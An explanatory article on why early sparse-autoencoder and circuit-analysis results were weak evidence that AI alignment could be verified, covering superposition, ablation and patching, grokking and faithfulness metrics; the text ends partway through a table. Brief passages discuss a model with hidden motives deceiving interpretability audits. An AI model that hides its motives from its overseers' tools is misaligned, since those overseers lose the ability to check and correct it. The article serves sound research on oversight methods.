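# Why early sparse-autoencoder and circuit demonstrations were weak evidence about verifying alignment

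## What the demonstrations showed and what verifying alignment asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by finding the parts inside it, working out what each one responds to, and tracing how they combine to produce behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls this a bottom-up approach. It is needed because developers don't write the rules that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces good text, and nobody designs the parts that form inside it. Anthropic wrote in October 2023 that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but not why that arithmetic yields the behaviour they see, which makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe."

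In papers published in 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere worked out small mechanisms inside language models, extracted millions of readable concepts, and changed what models wrote by turning single concepts up or down. Some readers took these results as a sign that people would soon be able to verify alignment. Verifying alignment means establishing, to a stated confidence, that a model has no motives that would lead it to act against its overseers, including in situations nobody has tested.

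### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the activation. Each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so we can't interpret the model simply by matching each neuron to one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests that browsers send to web servers, and Korean text. They call such neurons polysemantic.

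A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, which is a pattern across many neurons. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction they take to represent one concept. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with one another only slightly. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because otherwise the small interferences add up.

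Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks and observed superposition, with features settling into triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Some of that uncertainty remains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still raises the question of whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. According to the survey, whether one can certify from activations alone that a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on the starting list of features, the error tolerated and the kind of decoder allowed. So "all the features in a model" is not yet a definite set, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to check them all.

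### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few features from a large set, researchers can try to recover that set from many recorded activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tackles this problem with relatively little compute. Researchers train it to reconstruct the first network's activations as sums of a few dictionary entries. The equations below follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

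An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $D$ numbers, and computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a list of $D$ weights for feature $i$. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add up", $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a constant that shifts the result, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

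$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The list $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert\right]$$

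The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over many activations. The term $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The sum after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its feature's direction, $\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert$, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long.

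In a toy example, a layer has two neurons and the SAE's dictionary has three features of length 1: A with direction (1, 0), B with (−0.6, 0.8) and C with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses these same vectors as its weights, every bias is zero, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. For the activation (3, 0.5), feature A gets 3. B gets −1.8 + 0.4 = −1.4 and C gets −2.2, and ReLU turns both into 0. The SAE therefore picks out A alone, even though three features share two neurons. The decoder returns (3, 0), so the reconstruction error is 0.5² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the loss is 0.55.

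Suppose instead that A is present at strength 3 and B at strength 2. Their sum is the activation (1.8, 1.6), from which this encoder computes 1.8 for A and only 0.2 for B, nearly missing B. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, so features interfere with each other less, but this interference is why the method relies so heavily on sparsity.

The leftover 0.5 in the earlier case could be noise or the trace of a fourth concept missing from the dictionary, and the loss is the same either way. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything to a person. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for interpretability and write that they have no clear "ground truth" to aim at. Bricken and colleagues had spent some time looking for a better measure and found none that satisfied them.

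### From what correlates to what causes

A feature can be active whenever a topic comes up without influencing what the model writes. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) shows how easily a correlation can mislead, using the example of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect some property. A probe for dog heads will succeed at a layer of a vision model that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog head. The probe's success would wrongly suggest that the layer already has a dog-head detector.

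Researchers look for causes by ablation, which means removing a component's activation, often by setting it to zero, and seeing what changes. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated features one at a time. Of the ten features most active on the prompt, only three were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento". Ablation can also show how little a model depends on any one component. The 2026 survey reports that removing a single neuron that tracks the context of a text raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

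Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. For example, researchers can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy one component's activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. After enough of these experiments, researchers can propose a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. They then have to check its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the model computes.

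Anthropic noted in October 2023 that all this is far easier than the same work on brains, because an experimenter can record every neuron in a neural network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

### What people claimed for the results

Several groups worked out the circuits that small models use for narrow tasks, such as choosing which of two names should end a sentence. Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues a month later, extracted readable features from small language models. Bricken's team studied a one-layer model and turned its 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Anthropic also strengthened one feature until Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI found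 16 million features in GPT-4, as Axios reported in *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024).

Anthropic's public announcement of May 2024 presented the Sonnet work as the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model." Olah told the New York Times that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock." He did not specify what that was, but he may have meant scaling. According to the paper's introduction, the team's major concern after the one-layer result had been that the method would not scale to large models. In *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, a report for TIME, Perrigo (2024) wrote of big implications for the safety of present and future systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the direction of the work to an MRI scan. In the same article, Olah said that if researchers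 could really understand these systems, they might be able to tell safe models from those that only appear safe. He added that this would take a lot of progress.

The paper itself was much more guarded. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned readers not to infer much from them, since the human writing used to train any such model contains many stories of betrayal and killer robots. They wrote that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that their work had not shown any to be useful. The public announcement repeated much of this near its end. It acknowledged that the features found were a small subset, that finding all of the model's features with the current method would take more computing power than training the model had, and that the team still had to show that the features could improve safety. OpenAI was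 cautious too, and Axios reported its difficulty with the many features that showed no clear pattern.

Both Anthropic documents made clear by the end that nobody had certified anything, but the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already told governments otherwise. In a 2023 briefing to the US President, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, it responded to the complaint that AI models are "black boxes" by writing that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, and the programmer John Carmack. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts what followed. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false.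 Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, admitted when pressed that it was untrue. Carmack said he had not proofread what he signed. The essay's guess is that the field has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go.

After the Sonnet paper appeared, people also disputed whether Anthropic's publicity deserved some of the blame. Critics said that sweeping summary lines, such as the claim that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", and a press campaign around each release predictably leave outsiders thinking the problem is solved. Defenders answered that the team had always listed the remaining work, and that the false sentence came from the investors themselves.

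The defenders have the better case about the memo, which named no research. It also predates the Sonnet paper, so of Anthropic's two big announcements, only the one from October 2023 could have influenced it. That announcement described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". A hopeful investor might read this as "solved", but the announcement treated the obstacle as still unresolved. An undated Anthropic information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, even opens by stating that nobody understands how large language models work. The critics' broader worry still holds, because a reader who saw only the headlines in May 2024 would have learned of the advance long before the reservations.

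### Finding something and missing nothing

Demonstrations and verification differ partly in the kind of claim they must support. Bricken and colleagues aptly called their close studies of single features an "existence proof", because one good case is enough to show that a model contains a readable feature for Arabic script. Verifying alignment requires support for a claim about everything in the model and every situation it may meet. Even a thousand correctly labelled features do not rule out a dangerous motive in the part of the model that nobody has labelled.

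Olah had described the demand similarly a year before the Sonnet paper. He wrote that for safety, people want to make claims like "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally makes claims about average behaviour on familiar kinds of data, and the worry is about the worst case on unfamiliar kinds. He tentatively suggested that enumerating a complete set of features might let researchers reason about all of a model's behaviour, but called the idea vague and highly speculative. The Sonnet dictionaries were a long way from providing such a set. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model contains and no way of knowing when they had found them all, and they thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude.

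Verifying alignment also requires more than completeness. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary of earlier conversations with him, describes interpretability as an audit before release, in which developers inspect the model and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. The summary adds the condition that the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, but a model with motives worth hiding is the most likely to do so.

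### How far a result should move a belief

None of this makes the demonstrations worthless as evidence. A result can fall far short of verification and still make it more likely that verification will come. How much more likely depends on a comparison that enthusiasm tends to skip: how probable was this result if the methods will one day verify alignment, and how probable was it if they never will? Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

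$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{methods can one day verify})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{methods cannot})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out 20% confident that the methods can one day verify alignment, which is odds of 0.25. A team then publishes a set of readable features. This result had a 95% chance of appearing if the methods can one day verify alignment, and an 80% chance if they cannot. The second figure is high because readable features are much easier to get than a guarantee about motives. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to about 0.30 and the reader's confidence to about 23%.

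If the chance of the result were still 95% when the methods can verify alignment, but only 10% when they cannot, confidence would have risen to about 70%. An impressive result is therefore weak evidence by itself, because its strength as evidence depends almost entirely on how likely a method that will never be good enough was to produce it anyway.

A failure would have been stronger evidence than a success. On the original numbers, finding no readable features had a 5% chance if the methods can verify alignment and a 20% chance if they cannot, so it would have cut confidence that they can from 20% to about 6%. The early work deserves credit for succeeding when it could have failed. Repeated successes add less than they seem to. Five successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise confidence from 20% to about 37%, but only if they were independent. The published demonstrations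 shared methods, ideas and often authors, so after the first readable features, later ones were less surprising whether or not the methods can verify alignment.

Selection pushes the ratio further towards 1, because researchers who can choose which of millions of features to show will find good examples whether or not the method is sound in general. Templeton and colleagues called their Kobe Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". A harder test, with the task fixed in advance and the answer hidden from the investigators, might succeed only 60% of the time even if the methods can one day verify alignment, and 10% of the time if they can't. A single pass would then raise the same reader's confidence from 20% to 60%.

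## Circuits worked out in small models

Before researchers extracted millions of features from a commercial model, the best evidence that they could understand a neural network came from circuits in small ones. Two circuits became standard examples, one in a tiny network that adds numbers and the other in a small language model that picks which of two names should end a sentence. The explanations of both circuits were detailed enough for other researchers to check, and they soon did.

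### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind modern language models. They trained it to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, and subtracting 113 leaves 17. The network had 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

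At first the network memorised its training pairs and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, long after it had stopped making mistakes on the training pairs, it suddenly got the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The team found that the trained network places numbers on circles and adds their angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so adding 1 to a number moves it $k/113$ of a full turn around the circle. The network they examined most closely relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

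Take 50 + 80 at frequency 14. Fifty steps come to 700/113 of a turn, and dropping the whole turns leaves 22/113, or 70.1°. Eighty steps leave 103/113, or 328.1°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two using the school identities for adding angles. With $\alpha$ for the angle of 50 and $\beta$ for the angle of 80, these give:

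$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta \approx 0.34 \times 0.85 + 0.94 \times 0.53 \approx 0.79$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta \approx 0.94 \times 0.85 - 0.34 \times 0.53 \approx 0.62$$

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17 on this circle. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the same point.

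To turn the angle into an answer, the model computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate $c$ from 0 to 112 and adds up the results for the five frequencies. If we weight the frequencies equally for simplicity, the right answer, 17, scores 1 at each frequency and 5 in total. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers would almost tie. The candidate 25 is eight steps away from 17, and at frequency 14 eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 25 scores 0.998. At the other four frequencies it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so its total is only about 1.40.

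Few explanations of any network have as much support as this one. A formula using only the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained most of the neuron's activity, and replacing all 433 with simple formulas raised the error by only 3%. When the team deleted everything in the output except these five frequencies, the error fell by 70%, and when they deleted the five frequencies instead, the network did no better than chance.

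Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to watch the circuit form. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training if it had used only the five frequencies. The circuit grew steadily between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. An alignment auditor would love to have an internal measurement like this, which changes before the model's behaviour does. But the team could build the measure only after analysing the finished network, so it gave no advance warning, and they wrote that they had no general way to predict when performance on unseen pairs would jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, such measures still typically work backwards from the end of training, and researchers have demonstrated them most completely in the controlled setting of grokking.

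### Choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 Small, an existing language model rather than one built for the experiment. OpenAI released it in 2019, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The team generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

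The proposed circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The researchers found it by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They replaced the signal from one head to a chosen destination with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap shrank.

Read forwards, the explanation starts at "went", where Previous Token Heads record that the previous word was "John". At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John", meaning that they draw information from its position. Induction Heads attend to "went", where they find the Previous Token Heads' record. Both routes signal that the name has occurred before, and where. At the last word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) collect this signal from the second "John" and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which copy whichever name they attend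 to into the output. The signal steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", mostly by marking its position in the sentence and partly by marking the name itself, so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its score.

The remaining two classes are Negative Name Mover Heads and Backup Name Mover Heads. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The team discovered the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident, when they ablated all the Name Movers at once and the gap fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. This is a problem for verifying a model by ablation, because removing a component may change almost nothing even when that component produces most of the behavior in normal operation.

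Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap. To test minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit contributed, and each accounted for at least 1% of the gap. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the gap changed equally in both. It did when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But a search for hard cases found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's gap differ from the model's by 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. Parts of the model outside the circuit could therefore produce much of the gap. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about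 as faithful, and did about as badly in the same search.

The team also left GPT-2 Small's layers of neurons largely unexplained, although ablating all but the first made the model unable to do the task.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift of the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. The circuit led the researchers to this weakness, although they acknowledged that people could have found such simple examples without it.

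### Tasks with short, guessable answers

Neither task was chosen at random from the things networks do. Wang and colleagues wrote that they chose theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". The algorithm is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which anyone can write down before examining the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reused the task on GPT-2 Small, lists other conveniences: the right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit), so success is easy to score, and the sentences vary in controlled ways. Modular addition is even more convenient because researchers can test the network on every possible input.

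Patching depends on these conveniences. It needs a pair of prompts that differ only in the feature being studied, such as which name appears twice, and a number that measures whether the output changed as expected. A researcher looking for a motive to deceive has neither, because they don't know which situations would bring out the motive, what the matching innocent situations would be, or which word in the output would reveal it. They also have no three-step algorithm to look for. Success on the name task was quite likely whether or not the same methods will ever work on motives, so by the reasoning of the previous section, it should change our confidence in verification only slightly.

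People still raise this objection. In late 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published evidence that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. The pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that much depends on which texts the company had used, and asked for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn on the spot. The post also suggests that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does. The name circuit met this standard when it led researchers to the doubled-name failure, but not on the original 15 templates, where a reader of the prompt already expects "Mary".

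### One behaviour, several explanations

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks with the same behaviour can use different mechanisms, so a good explanation of modular addition in one network may not hold for another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many small transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method described above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that every position counted equally, the network still placed its numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers and worked out which slice of the circle the midpoint fell in. They call this method the Pizza, after the slices.

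This works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. The method has trouble with opposite numbers, because the midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall on the centre although their sums differ. The network uses several circles, which makes up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

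After the team isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in this network's output scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. A researcher who stopped at finding circles, or who settled for a 75% fit, would have named the wrong algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that the team trained arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. The team left a detailed analysis of the others for later.

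None of this refutes Nanda and colleagues, since a network much like theirs does use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues also needed interpretability methods to tell the algorithms apart, which counts in favour of the field. But an explanation of one trained network doesn't necessarily apply to another, even when both get every answer right, so an auditor who verified one model couldn't assume that its successor works the same way.

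More than one explanation can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else and checking whether what remained still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The team also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits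 in its last few layers alone.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which may be why so many explanations fit. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, which suggests that richer tasks narrow the choice. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would. They also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets people predict and control a model. That view is reasonable for many purposes but less reassuring for verification, because two explanations can match on every tested input and still differ on an untested one.

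### What patching and faithfulness scores measure

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole component, hoping to find the direction that represents a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can produce a convincing false positive. One example in the paper is a network that turns a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

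Suppose we run this network on 1, which gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second entries. The runs differ along this direction because their first entries differ, and the patch spreads that difference over both entries, producing (3, 2, 1). This switches on a pathway that the network never uses, yet the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would if we had found where the network stores its input.

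Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. A layer of neurons between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads seemed to contribute little to the name task. The team patched in activations from sentences with the two names in the opposite order, which should have made the model favour the wrong name. Patching the whole layer widened the gap between right and wrong names by 8%. Patching a single direction within the layer, found by optimisation, cut the gap by 46.7%, so that direction appeared to matter much more than the layer containing it. When they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect dropped to 13.5%.

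The same search also found a direction in the main stream of activations, which all the heads read from and add to. Patching this direction reversed the gap on average and flipped 75% of the predictions, and most of the effect survived the check that had exposed the false direction. The team could tell the two directions apart largely because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit.

According to Méloux and colleagues, the researchers who developed the search method replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate what a model does. Someone who only wants to control an output can accept that, but an auditor needs to know what the model uses when nobody is intervening.

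The 87% faithfulness score also depended on how the test was run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test on the name circuit, varying choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. They ablated either whole components or just the connections between them, replaced the original activations with either averages or activations from another prompt, and did this either at every word or only at the words the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

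Even the order of the arithmetic changed a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by scoring the prompts separately.

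The scores varied widely across individual prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences. This may be the most serious of these findings for verification, because an average can hide the worst case.

Miller and colleagues blame much of the variation on vague questions. Setting a head to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that decides this. Replacing the head with an average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the mechanism that chooses between names. The team also tested automatic circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers compiled from written programs, whose algorithms were therefore known. Three methods recovered the correct circuit exactly once the search and the reference circuit used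 the same kind of ablation. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if researchers say exactly what they removed and how, but a score of 87% doesn't mean that they understand 87% of the behaviour.

Extreme scores also occur outside the name task. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read ambiguous sentences, reports one circuit whose gap was about three and a half times the full model's and another whose gap was only 7% of the full model's.

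### Trying larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model finds the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters performed at about chance level on these questions, while the largest version chose the correct letter 68% of the time.

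The team successfully located the relevant parts of the model, which were 32 of its more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of its 80 neuron layers. Together these accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. When the team patched the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the first question's letter.

The team had less success explaining what these parts represent. They concentrated on heads that attend to the correct letter, and guessed that these heads track something like "the Nth item in a list". They compressed the signals that steer the heads into three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads evidently used a general notion of list position mixed with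 something specific to those four letters. The team thought such details would probably matter for odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D, and auditors worry about odd inputs.

This was also a favourable case, because Lieberum and colleagues studied only six subjects in which Chinchilla does well and did not examine how the model determines which answer is correct. Their work is decent evidence that researchers can find components in a large model, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what those components will do on unfamiliar inputs.

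Anthropic published a broader study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's neurons, made of sparse features much like those of an SAE. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph showing which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the next word. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, features for a possible rhyme were active before the model began writing the line that would end with it.

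These behaviours are much more interesting than choosing between two names. The researchers also reported that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases came from among the successes. Even in those cases, they wrote, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The success rate is more useful to readers than another good example would be, because most demonstrations are published without a count of failed attempts. But it measures success at explaining one prompt at a time, not the model's behaviour as a whole.

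### Fruit flies or quirks

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow choice by comparing it to biology, where researchers study model organisms such as fruit flies to learn things that hold for other species. The comparison has some support. Researchers first described induction heads in toy transformers with no layers of neurons, and Wang's team then found them in GPT-2 Small, where they served an unexpected purpose. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they correctly predicted two new effects. A network could lose its general solution if it trained further on too little data, and with an intermediate amount it would generalise only partly. The name circuit also proved useful to Makelov and colleagues and to Miller and colleagues, who used it to expose problems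 with the field's own tools.

Methods developed on small models carry over to larger ones better than findings do. Patching worked on Chinchilla, but the mechanism of the name circuit may not hold even in GPT-2 Medium, the next model up. In a preliminary look at that model, Wang's team again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some didn't attend to the two names as the Name Movers do.

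The name task is also becoming less useful as a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit, lists its main classes of heads and wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic (Wang and his co-authors worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley). An AI agent that now "discovers" this circuit may only be remembering it, so its success would be weak evidence that it could explain an unfamiliar model.

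In 2025, as part of a wider change of strategy, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided that toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small were not robustly useful settings for research. The team used "robustly useful" for settings that look worthwhile from several points of view, not just under one theory of how the work will help. It thought these models were so far from frontier systems that researchers could too easily end up studying quirks. It still allowed such projects, but wanted them to have a convincing link to a safety goal and a concrete task for measuring progress. Nanda himself had spent years making the small cases work. He had led the work on modular addition and co-written the papers on Chinchilla and on misleading patches.

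## Catalogues of features judged by examples and scores

Circuit analysis starts with a behaviour that researchers have picked and works back to the parts that produce it. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features before anyone has decided what to look for. Templeton and colleagues thought this might matter a great deal for safety. While studying a prompt that made Claude give an untruthful answer, they found an active feature for inner conflict, which they might not have thought to search for. But the method produces thousands or millions of unnamed features, with no correct list to compare them against, so researchers have to decide what each feature means and whether the catalogue as a whole is any good.

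### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from their one-layer model. They chose such a small model partly because its features affect the output almost directly, which makes it easy to see what each feature does. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features.

One of the best-documented examples is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text are Arabic, but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature are. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature. No single neuron in the first model matched the feature, and the closest one responded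 to a mixture of non-English languages.

This is solid evidence about one feature. The team could collect it because a simple program can identify Arabic characters, and they acknowledged that they had "cherry-picked" features that were easy to analyse this way. Nobody has a comparable program for identifying every sentence in which a speaker is deceiving someone.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many features in the larger SAEs were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

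| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Each SAE used fewer than 300 features per token on average and left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

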